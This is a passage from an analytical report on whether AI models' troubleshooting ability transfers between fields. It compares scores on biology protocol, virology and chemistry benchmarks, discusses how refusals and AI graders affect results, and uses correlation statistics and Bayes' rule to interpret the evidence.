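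Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. In August 2025, the highest-scoring model in OpenAI's comparison, o3, was below that level. By June 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 44.1%, and Astra scored 48.4% in September.

Astra scores about 13 points below OpenAI's expert threshold on ProtocolQA and 12 points above it on TroubleshootingBench. This is evidence against simple recall, because models that mainly recalled published text should do best against experts on ProtocolQA. It doesn't establish a general troubleshooting skill, however, because the difference could come as much from the experts as from the models. The errors planted in ProtocolQA are obvious ones in well-known procedures, which should suit experienced scientists. The mistakes in TroubleshootingBench are subtler, and the experts may have had little practice with a particular colleague's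 procedure.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the role of domain knowledge. It compares GPT-5.5 with a version trained further on life-science data, and with GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | With biology training | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
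| ProtocolQA, written answers | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| Labwork Bench | 55.8% | 63.2% | not given |

(Labwork Bench is OpenAI's private test of how changes to a protocol affect the result.)

The biology training added about nine points on TroubleshootingBench and seven on Labwork Bench, but didn't help with virology, which OpenAI hadn't specifically included in the training. This fits the view that troubleshooting depends on knowledge specific to each field, even within biology. Extra computation also raised the TroubleshootingBench score, so performance doesn't depend on knowledge alone. Neither the training nor the extra computation helped on ProtocolQA, perhaps because the remaining questions have several reasonable answers and the grader accepts only one.

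The nine-point gain has two weaknesses as evidence. With 156 questions, the standard error of a difference between two independent scores near 50% is almost six points, though testing both models on the same questions should reduce it. OpenAI also trained the biology model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so part of the gain may come from questions that GPT-5.5 declined to answer.

### Refusals

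Developers train models to decline some biology requests, and a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore reports a second score for Astra that counts every refusal as correct. The middle column below shows the score with refused questions excluded, calculated from the other two scores.

| Test | Experts | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
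| VCT | mean 22.1% | 55.8% | 60% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | median 42% | 41.4% | 43% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile 36.4% | 48.4% | 57% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80th percentile 63% | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% |

Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test. Depending on how those refusals are scored, it performs either at the level of a good expert or well above the 80% that experts reach by consensus. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and TroubleshootingBench because models may be close to the highest achievable scores on both. If so, the highest achievable score on TroubleshootingBench is far below 100%, which can happen when some answer keys are disputed or incomplete.

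Leaving out refused questions doesn't fully solve the problem either. SecureBio does this, and gives a pre-release version of Astra 57.8% on VCT. But in another set of tests, it found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its benchmarks, so the questions they did answer may have been easier than average. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a better method in *K-Bench*, which compared nine models on real requests from scientists. They kept only the 178 of 200 requests that every model had completed, so all the averages covered the same work.

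A developer's safety policy can lower a model's virology score without affecting its coding score, and a researcher comparing the two fields could mistake the difference for a lack of transfer in troubleshooting skill.

### Changes that scientists really made

*BenchBench-Protocol*, from August 2026, uses no planted errors. A team at Benchling, whose software many laboratories use to record experiments, compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted on the platform. The team turned the differences into 149 tasks based on 96 protocols. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task.

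The model receives a protocol and a question worded as a colleague might ask it. It can search the web, and it writes one answer. It must suggest a suitable change and work out how that change affects later steps. For example, if a scientist doubles the volume of a reaction, a later step that adds a fixed amount of buffer may also have to change.

Another model grades the answer against a list of criteria. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and earns $s_i$ = 0, 1 or 2 points, and the score is

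$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that fully meets the heaviest criterion, partly meets the next and misses the last earns 8 of 12 points, or 67%. A model can therefore get most of the credit while missing something that would ruin the experiment, unless the designers gave that criterion enough weight.

Only 29 of the tasks are mainly troubleshooting. In these, the model reads about a failed or strange result and must give the probable causes and either a fix or a test that would tell the causes apart. The largest groups of other tasks involve checking a plan, interpreting a result or deciding what to record. Each model answered every task ten times.

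| Model | Average score | Best of ten answers | Refused or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% | 7.1% |

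The designers chose difficult tasks and there is no expert score for comparison, so Opus 5's score of 59% doesn't mean it would get four in ten routine changes wrong. Formatting also affects the ranking. If GLM 5.2 had done as well on its unreadable answers as on the rest, it would have scored about 42% and moved from eighth place to fifth.

The grader was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models in the table. When Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it raised every model's score, and its own the most, from 55% to 66%, but the order of the models hardly changed. Brueckner and colleagues likewise found that three model judges broadly agreed on which systems were better but not on how good they were. Rankings from free-answer tests are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, so these tests are better suited to studying correlations than to comparing models with human experts.

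### Overall level and profile

The nine models differed mainly in their overall level of performance, and their scores in each area of biology in *BenchBench-Protocol* were consistent with this. All nine scored highest in molecular biology and cloning, excluding three areas with four tasks or fewer.

About 83% of the variation in scores across the six remaining areas comes from some models being better overall, and 11% from some areas being easier for all models. Only 6% comes from models doing unusually well or badly in particular areas, and some of that must be chance. Much of the 83% is due to Opus 5's large lead, but overall differences between models still account for 64% of the variation when Opus 5 is excluded, while the other two shares rise to 22% and 13%.

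This result is consistent with a general troubleshooting ability, but separate knowledge of each area could also explain it, because developers train their models on much the same scientific literature. The areas also resemble one another much more than they resemble software. The one chemical synthesis task had the widest spread, from 13% to 57%, but a single task is far too little evidence to show that chemistry is different.

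### Evidence and experience

A look through the failures suggested that the models were comparatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when the answer depended on what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. *BenchBench-Protocol* suggests that this shared weakness may explain their weaker results on troubleshooting and adaptation.

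Probability theory makes the difference clearer. To compare two possible causes $A$ and $B$ of a symptom, one can use Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{symptom})}{P(B \mid \text{symptom})} = \frac{P(\text{symptom} \mid A)}{P(\text{symptom} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how well each cause explains the symptom, and the other compares how common each cause was to begin with. When a PCR gel is empty, a forgotten ingredient and an inhibitor in the sample would both explain the result almost perfectly, so the more likely cause is the one that happens more often. Among beginners, a forgotten ingredient might be six times as common. Textbooks describe what each fault does but seldom give its frequency in a given laboratory, which people mostly learn from experience.

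A good test reduces the need for that experience. Suppose a control tube made from the same mixture shows a band, and that this happens 5% of the time when someone has forgotten an ingredient and 95% of the time when the sample contains an inhibitor. The odds then change from six to one in favour of the forgotten ingredient to about three to one against it. A coding agent can often get evidence like this in seconds, so it depends less on knowing which bugs are common. In *BenchBench-Protocol* the model has to answer at once, with no way to get the control result, so its score probably depends more on tacit knowledge than success in a laboratory would.

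Practice at debugging might improve how a model reads evidence and chooses tests, which are the skills that carry over between fields, but it probably won't teach the model how often people forget an ingredient. If so, a written test that doesn't let the model ask follow-up questions gives debugging practice little chance to help, and may miss some transfer that would appear if the model could investigate.

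The repeated answers partly support this account. The best of Opus 5's ten answers earned 75% on average, 16 points more than its typical answer, and Kimi K3 gained 17 points. So the models could often produce a better answer than they usually gave, as we would expect if they had trouble judging which of several plausible suggestions mattered most. Part of the gain is luck, since the best of ten answers may also be the one graded most generously. Choosing the best answer also requires the answer key. Even with that help, Opus 5 missed a quarter of the credit, which may depend on knowledge it doesn't have or on one scientist's choices that another would have made differently.

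## Chemistry: failed analyses, failed reactions and a test matched with biology

Software and biology tests differ in so many ways that a gap between their scores may come from the tests as much as from the fields. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoided some of these differences in its biology and chemistry tests. It wrote open-ended questions in both fields about troubleshooting common experimental problems, and used language models to grade the answers.

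### Biology and chemistry side by side

People with PhDs or similar experience scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and every leading model that AISI tests now does so. In biology, the best scores are almost 90% higher than the experts' in relative terms, which means about 83%. The same relative lead in chemistry would mean a score of about 72%.

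The troubleshooting questions belong to two larger sets, each with more than 280 questions, which also cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. On the full sets, models passed the biologists at the start of 2024 and later led them by up to 60%, while AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes chemistry as "fast catching up". However, the biologists had also scored lower than the chemists, which made them easier to pass.

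| Questions | Experts in biology | Experts in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Full sets | 38% | 48% |
| Troubleshooting only | 44% | 38% |

A model that scored 42% on all four question sets would outscore the biologists but not the chemists on the full sets, and the chemists but not the biologists on troubleshooting. The date on which models overtake experts therefore depends partly on how hard the experts found the questions, so it is poor evidence that models know one field better than the other.

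AISI keeps its questions secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check whether the two sets are equally difficult or what a good answer requires. If general advice such as "run a control" earns most of the credit, high scores in both fields could come from one set of strategies, but if the answers depend on how a particular reagent behaves, the same scores would mean that models know a lot about both fields.

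The AI graders add another uncertainty, and AISI is still working on ways to validate them. If they give higher scores to long, thorough answers, they would favour models over experts who wrote a few lines. If they are less accurate in chemistry than in biology, a model's performance could appear to differ between the two fields even when it is equally good at both. The models' advice does seem to have some practical value. In AISI's studies, novices who consulted a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed, although keener or better-organised people may also ask more questions.

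Models surpassed experts at troubleshooting in both chemistry and biology, which could reflect a shared troubleshooting skill, rising general capability or more knowledge of both fields. AISI reports trends without naming the models, so its results can't show whether a model that is unusually good at one kind of troubleshooting is also unusually good at the other.

### Faults in an instrument

Chemists often use a chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer to find out what a sample contains. In the chromatograph, a liquid (in LC-MS) or a gas (in GC-MS) carries the sample through a long column, and different substances come out at different times. The mass spectrometer then measures the masses of the charged particles that each substance produces.

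A small air leak in a GC-MS produces unexpected signals at masses 28 and 32, from nitrogen and oxygen. To find the leak, the chemist can blow a little argon around each joint and watch for a signal at mass 40, which appears when argon enters through the leak. This search is much closer to debugging software than troubleshooting a failed PCR is, because each test takes seconds and uses up no sample.

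In *LLMs as Lab Engineers*, Chen, Monshizadeh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ChemBench for work with these instruments. It is unrelated to the older ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. With the help of chemists, they gathered about 50 open-ended questions on preparing an instrument, checking its performance, developing a method for a new substance, and troubleshooting. Ten chemists scored each answer from one to five on six criteria, such as correctness and feasibility, without knowing which model had written it.

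| Model | Type | Size (billion parameters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCrow | GPT-4 with chemistry tools | not public | 4.50 |
| GPT-4o | General | not public | 4.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | not public | 4.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | General | not public | 3.78 |
| Pixtral Large | General | 124 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 671 | 3.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General | 400 | 3.45 |
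| ChemDFM | Trained on chemistry | 8 | 3.20 |
| ChemLLM | Trained on chemistry | 7 | 1.88 |

(Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training.)

The two models trained on chemistry came last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the general capabilities of the best commercial models may matter more than chemistry training. But the chemistry models are also tiny, so their size may explain the result, as it may for the small biology models. A fairer test would train a copy of a large model on chemistry and compare it with the original.

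ChemCrow is the exception among the specialised systems, perhaps because it is a large general model with extra tools. Those tools are designed for planning syntheses and discovering drugs, and it isn't obvious how they would help with a leaking joint. ChemCrow's lead over GPT-4o is only 0.09 points, which may be due to chance.

The models differed most on the benchmark's error-handling score, which covers admitting that information is missing, asking for it and suggesting checks. GPT-4o scored 4.41, ChemCrow 4.21 and Claude 3.92, while the other six models scored below 1.7. This matters for troubleshooting because someone who writes "my peaks are too wide" has left out most of what a diagnosis requires. Asking for the missing facts takes some knowledge of chemistry, but the habit of asking could carry over from other fields. It could also be a style that only some developers train for. The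 chemists agreed least about error handling, at 0.49 compared with 0.71 for correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In a follow-up, chemists pointed out what was wrong with the answers and three of the models revised them. After two rounds, Gemini's score had risen from 3.78 to 4.19, GPT-4o's from 4.41 to 4.60 and ChemDFM's from 3.20 to 3.35. Chen and colleagues treat this as a test of step-by-step reasoning, but part of the improvement came from the chemists' knowledge. The result is better evidence that larger general models are good at using corrections.

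Access to a searchable library of instrument manuals also helped. Experts preferred the answers written with the library in 66% of their judgements and those written without it in 28%. This probably overstates the benefit in a real laboratory, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions for this test from the same manuals, so the library was sure to contain the answers. The search put the right passage among its top five results 82% of the time. Still, the models evidently lacked some facts about the instruments, and general reasoning did not fully make up for the missing knowledge.

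### Seeing the symptom

Most of these questions describe the problem in words, so somebody has already noticed the symptom. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell what is happening, or what to do next, from photographs, spectra or instrument readouts from real laboratory work. Of its 756 questions, 664 concern organic synthesis (making carbon-based molecules) and the rest materials science.

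On 100 of the synthesis questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. Five chemists with or working towards PhDs averaged 45.9%, and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. With so few people, the gap of about two points between the best models and the PhD group means little. But the models did not show the large lead that AISI found on written questions.

Models did better on AISI's own questions with images, where they outperformed its experts in mid-2025, about a year later than on text. Those questions imitate problems a novice might have when following a protocol, such as contamination in a dish. LabOPBench is drawn from the records of working laboratories, and its questions may depend more on what happened earlier in the experiment. The models did worst on the steps after a reaction, such as extraction and purification, where a chemist has to interpret the sample based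 on everything done to it so far.

Li and colleagues found that 40% of the errors in the three best models' answers came from misreading the evidence. In another 36%, the conclusion or the recommended action did not fit the evidence. One question was about thin-layer chromatography, in which a solvent carries the parts of a mixture up a plate at different speeds. The pattern on the plate showed that the solvent was unsuitable, but one model's answer attributed it to too much sample. A chemist who followed that advice would have applied a smaller spot and got the same poor separation.

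When the researchers replaced the pictures with ones from other experiments, the average score of the eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models therefore use the pictures, but they still get about half their usual score without the right one. A good score on such a test partly reflects knowledge of what normally goes wrong at a given stage.

### Will the reaction work?

Reactions can fail because of how two particular molecules behave together, and no manual covers most of the possible pairs. Tests of written procedures avoid this difficulty. *ChemReason-Bench* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand a synthesis as a sequence of operations. Li and colleagues describe its tasks as ordering steps, checking procedures, completing them within given constraints, choosing between options and explaining. Data Party THU's *Can Large Language Models Design Chemical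 Synthesis?* reports that completing missing steps remained difficult, and that models trained on chemistry again lagged behind the best general ones. Checking a procedure resembles finding a planted error in a biology protocol, but a procedure without errors can still give no product.

*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tests whether models can predict if a reaction succeeded, given the ingredients, the intended product and the conditions. The three work at onepot AI, a company with an automated chemistry laboratory, and used unpublished results from its experiments, so models can't have memorized them. For each of eight common types of reaction, they chose 40 attempts that had worked and 40 that hadn't, so guessing would be right half the time.

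| Predictor | All eight types | Chan–Lam | Suzuki–Miyaura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 76% | 68% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 65% | 44% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5, medium effort | 62% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-Rosalind, medium effort | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 52% | 52% | 50% |

(Chan–Lam and Suzuki–Miyaura reactions use metals to join two molecules. With 80 attempts of each type, a score in the last two columns has a standard error of five or six points.)

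Most of the language models did little better than guessing. More reasoning didn't help, and Opus 5 fell from 65% at low effort to 62% at high effort. Models outside the Claude family generally predicted success too often. A model that always predicts success would score 50%, which is what GPT-5.5 scored on Suzuki–Miyaura reactions at every level of effort.

The statistical model was a logistic regression, which adds up a few weighted features of a reaction and turns the total into a probability. It can't reason about chemistry, but Wang and colleagues had trained it on the company's own data, so it had learned which kinds of reaction tend to fail in that laboratory. The language models had no such record, and lacking it lowered even the best one's score by 11 points. Models also seemed to lack knowledge of how often each fault occurs when they troubleshot biology protocols.

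GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, did no better than GPT-5.5, although extra biology training had helped with troubleshooting biology protocols. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests differ in more than their subject, but it suggests that learning laboratory biology may do little to help a model predict whether two molecules will react.

Wang and colleagues also came close to testing repair. They collected 95 pairs of Suzuki–Miyaura reactions that differed only in the catalyst, with one reaction in each pair having worked and the other having failed. The models had to pick the catalyst that worked, which is the choice a chemist faces when trying to rescue a failed reaction. No model did significantly better than chance. With 95 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest ability to choose catalysts.

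### The right cause, dismissed

Models are similarly optimistic when they predict a reaction's yield. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, describe a benchmark of 1,078 chemistry tasks, 50 of which ask for the yield of a real reaction. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within ten percentage points of the measured value. The best of 14 models was right 26% of the time, no better than giving the same number for every reaction. When the measured yield was below 20%, only one of 140 predictions was correct.

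In one of these tasks, a reaction with a palladium catalyst contained an isoxazole additive. The model GLM-5.3 considered whether the additive might poison the catalyst by binding to it and stopping it from working, but dismissed the idea as "speculative" and called the additive "mostly innocuous". It predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%.

GLM-5.3 had the relevant chemical knowledge, since it raised the right concern without help, but it wrongly judged the problem unlikely in this reaction.

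Predicting a yield is not the same as troubleshooting, though. A troubleshooter already knows that the reaction failed, and that is strong evidence. Suppose a model thinks there is a 10% chance that the additive poisons the catalyst. Suppose also that a poisoned reaction gives almost no product 95% of the time, and that other reactions of this kind do so 5% of the time. Once the model learns that there was almost no product, the probability of poisoning becomes

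$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68$$

The concern that GLM-5.3 dismissed would then be its leading explanation for the failure. A model can therefore be poor at predicting outcomes and still be reasonable at troubleshooting. This may partly explain why AISI's results differ from these. AISI's questions describe common problems that have already happened, while onepot-Bench and Crucible's yield tasks require predictions about particular molecules before the model has seen any result.

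Some benchmarks now check a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *From Answers to States* (2026) covers 18 kinds of chemistry task, including yield prediction, and has models state their intermediate claims in a fixed format that software can check. This works well for claims about a molecule's structure, but it is harder to check by rule whether an additive will poison a catalyst, and often only an experiment can settle it.

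### Tools and simulated experiments

Crucible gives its models 75 chemistry tools, such as programs that calculate energies or plan syntheses. It also includes 50 optimization tasks that imitate laboratory feedback. In these, the model chooses the conditions for a reaction, receives the yield that chemists measured under those conditions, and chooses again until its budget runs out. If $y$ is the best yield it found, $y_{\max}$ the best available and $\bar{y}_{\text{rand}}$ the best that the same number of random choices would find on average, the score is

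$$\frac{y - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}{y_{\max} - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}$$

with negative values counted as zero. For example, if random choices would reach 60% and the best conditions give 90%, a model that finds 70% scores 0.33.

| Model | All tasks, no tools | All tasks, with tools | Optimization tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.212 | 0.540 | 0.379 |
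| Gemma-4-31B | 0.181 | 0.450 | 0.429 |
| Ling-3.0-Flash | 0.183 | 0.380 | 0.464 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.148 | 0.302 | 0.418 |

All 14 models did much better with tools, and the stronger models usually gained more. Most of the tools calculate or look things up, so most of this gain doesn't come from experimental feedback. The optimization tasks better measure how well models use results, and the models rank very differently on them. The rank correlation between the overall score and the optimization score is about −0.4. With only 14 models, that could easily be chance, but we would expect a strong positive correlation if general capability decided everything.

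One reason is that the stronger models stuck with the options they initially favored. Many of the optimization tasks involve choosing a ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst and changes how it behaves. In most of the Suzuki–Miyaura tasks, the ligand triphenylphosphine gave the highest average yield. The three best models overall started with two other ligands, XPhos and SPhos, and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, so they got little feedback that could have corrected their choice.

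Models also ignored results that they already had. In another Crucible task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to work out the structure of an unknown molecule. A tool reported that the candidate it preferred had the wrong chemical formula, but the model still ranked that candidate above one with the right formula. Agents that investigate failing computer systems make a similar mistake when they retrieve the decisive evidence and then don't use it. The two fields seem to share this weakness, and it has little to do with knowledge of either, so a training method that fixed it in software might also help in chemistry.

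Liu and colleagues tested mainly models with downloadable weights and none of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best current models may use feedback better. *ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, includes some stronger models. The model receives an unlabelled solid or liquid in a simulated laboratory and has to identify it by requesting tests. Like troubleshooting, this requires choosing a test that separates the remaining possibilities, but it isn't troubleshooting because nothing has gone wrong. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, identified between 24% and 67% of 200 substances. A simulator returns cleaner results than real laboratory tests would.

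### A low yield in a robotic laboratory

The strongest evidence that a model can help fix a real reaction comes from a project by OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one. They worked on Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a nitrogen atom in one molecule to a carbon atom in another. Drug chemists would like to use it on primary sulfonamides, but the yields are usually low. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, in *TEMPO improves generality and decreases oxidative deboronation*, say this is because the nitrogen in a sulfonamide is not very reactive and the boronic acid that supplies the carbon tends to break down. Chemists already knew about the problem, and Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model*, had looked for better conditions for the same reaction.

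GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, a stable compound often used in other reactions. Molecule.one's system, Maria, turned the proposal into detailed instructions, and its robotic laboratory ran 10,080 very small reactions in two rounds. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. After the first round, the system proposed follow-up experiments that showed a much cheaper relative of TEMPO works almost as well.

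Very small reactions can give misleading results, so chemists repeated 14 combinations of ingredients by hand at a larger scale. The yield rose in 11 of them and more than doubled in eight. If TEMPO made no difference and each yield were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more increases would happen about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The average yield was still only 25% of the possible product.

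People did much of the work. According to OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, chemists reviewed the highest-ranked ideas at the end of each phase and passed a few on with suggestions. They chose four proposals to test in the laboratory from the thousands the system had generated. They also removed one solvent from the plan because it might have reacted with some of the stronger oxidants. The experiments supported three of the four proposals and disproved one.

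The Molecule.one project leader, who writes as sjastrzebski, recalls in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that GPT-5.4 initially expressed doubts about whether TEMPO would work. The model treated TEMPO mainly as a way to learn how the reaction works, and its explanations of the chemistry were sometimes unclear or simplistic. The robots tested ten oxidants on many combinations of ingredients, and TEMPO stood out. With fewer experiments available, sjastrzebski thinks the model would probably have dropped the idea.

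The laboratory therefore supplied the judgement that models lack when they have to predict an outcome from a description. In onepot-Bench, the slightly newer GPT-5.5 was right about Chan–Lam reactions only 49% to 54% of the time. A model like that can't choose the best of ten additives by thought alone, but it doesn't have to if a robot can try all ten. If each suggestion has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ suggestions works is

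$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each experiment has a 10% chance of success, ten independent experiments have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Running many experiments also averages out noise, making modest improvements visible. Coding agents get both advantages with little effort.

The model still had to put a useful additive on the list, and its suggestion surprised the chemists. It's hard to say how much credit the model deserves, because TEMPO is a well-known oxidant and a chemist who tested ten common oxidants might have found the same effect. To measure the model's contribution, Molecule.one could give the same laboratory and the same number of reactions to a team of chemists, a program that picks additives at random and several different models. If models that are good at debugging software needed fewer reactions than other models with the same knowledge of chemistry, that would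 be good evidence that skill in choosing and interpreting tests carries over to chemistry.

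## How strongly scores in different fields go together

AISI's results don't show whether the models that are best at troubleshooting in one field are also best in others. Answering that would require scores for many named models on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, has compared models this way in other subjects.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* computed the rank correlation between models' scores on each pair of 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a change of subject lowered the correlation only a little.

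The correlation between debugging and laboratory troubleshooting could well be lower than 0.68. Epoch's categories are maths, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for laboratory troubleshooting. Maths and coding are also alike in that a computer can check the answers, which makes training cheaper than it is for laboratory work.

Some correlations are also well below the median. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median correlation between a benchmark and this index is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, even though every benchmark compared is an input to the index.

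### One large component and a small one

Principal component analysis is a way to summarise a large table of scores with a few numbers. Imagine a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with every column rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A computer then gives each benchmark a weight $w$ and adds up each model's weighted scores $z$:

$$C = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_K z_K$$

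To find the first component, the computer picks the weights that make $C$ differ as much as possible between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the first component to get the second.

If all $K$ benchmarks correlate with one another equally, at $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

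Five unrelated benchmarks would therefore give a share of 20%, and five that correlate at 0.71 would give 77%. With many benchmarks, the share is close to $r$.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component explains about half the variance in the benchmark scores behind Epoch's index. All the benchmarks have positive and fairly similar weights on this component. For example, the weight is 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, and 0.29 for Aider Polyglot, a coding test. Many models hadn't taken all the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the scores look a little more closely related than they are.

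The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It separates agentic work, such as using a computer to finish an office task, from very hard maths and the interpretation of images and video. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. It may therefore reflect the two companies' priorities as much as any natural division between tasks.

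It isn't obvious where laboratory troubleshooting would fall on this dimension. Investigating a fault step by step resembles agentic work, but reading a gel resembles the image tests. A model with the profile of a strong coding agent might choose good experiments and still misread the results.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve the model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for progress in all of them.

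We can't tell from scores alone whether a model's skill transferred from one field to another or was trained separately in each. Two models could have the same coding and biology scores even if one was trained on both coding exercises and biology problems, while the other was trained only on coding exercises and improved at biology as a result.

Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent reading in its second component. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would need less if every improvement spread freely to other fields. But they might buy it even if improvements do spread.

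Researchers could learn more by giving models an unusual test that they can't have seen and checking whether the scores follow general capability. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know which tests are unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training. Tests on which the best models do badly may also attract more attention, which would bias the evidence.

The unpublished reaction results in onepot-Bench come fairly close to this kind of test. Most language models predicted whether a reaction had worked little better than chance, although several of them were among the best at coding. This fits the contingent reading better. But a written description of a reaction may not contain enough information to predict the result, in which case even a very general ability wouldn't help much.

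Neither reading settles whether troubleshooting is one skill. On the deep reading, general capability already explains why a model that is good at debugging also does well in chemistry, so no distinct troubleshooting skill is needed to explain it. On the contingent reading, troubleshooting could be a separate ability that serves every field, or each field could need its own troubleshooting ability. On that reading, the correlation would also weaken if developers kept paying for progress in software but stopped paying for it in biology.

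### What release dates do to a correlation

Two scores can also rise together simply because newer models are better at most things. Suppose that scores on a coding test and a chemistry test both rise by 20 points a year. Each model also does somewhat better or worse than is typical for its date, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and these deviations are completely unrelated between the two tests. If the release dates are spread evenly over $T$ years, the correlation is

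$$r = \frac{(20T)^2/12}{(20T)^2/12 + 8^2}$$

The correlation between coding and chemistry scores is 0.82 for models released over three years but only 0.12 for models released over six months, even though coding and chemistry are related in the same way in both cases.

Real collections of scores often cover long periods. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* covers 27 models over three years, during which the top score on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test more than quadrupled. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would score the later model higher.

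A partial correlation removes the effect of a third quantity, such as the release date $t$, from the correlation between scores $x$ and $y$:

$$r_{xy \cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

If two scores correlate at 0.85 and each correlates at 0.9 with release date, this gives

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{0.04}{0.19} \approx 0.21$$

The shared trend over time would by itself produce a correlation of 0.81 between fields, so it could account for nearly all of the observed 0.85. This result depends heavily on how closely the scores follow the date.

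| Correlation of each score with release date | What remains of 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 |

The remaining correlation is also uncertain. With 20 models, a partial correlation of 0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.61. It would take nearly 90 models for the interval to exclude zero.

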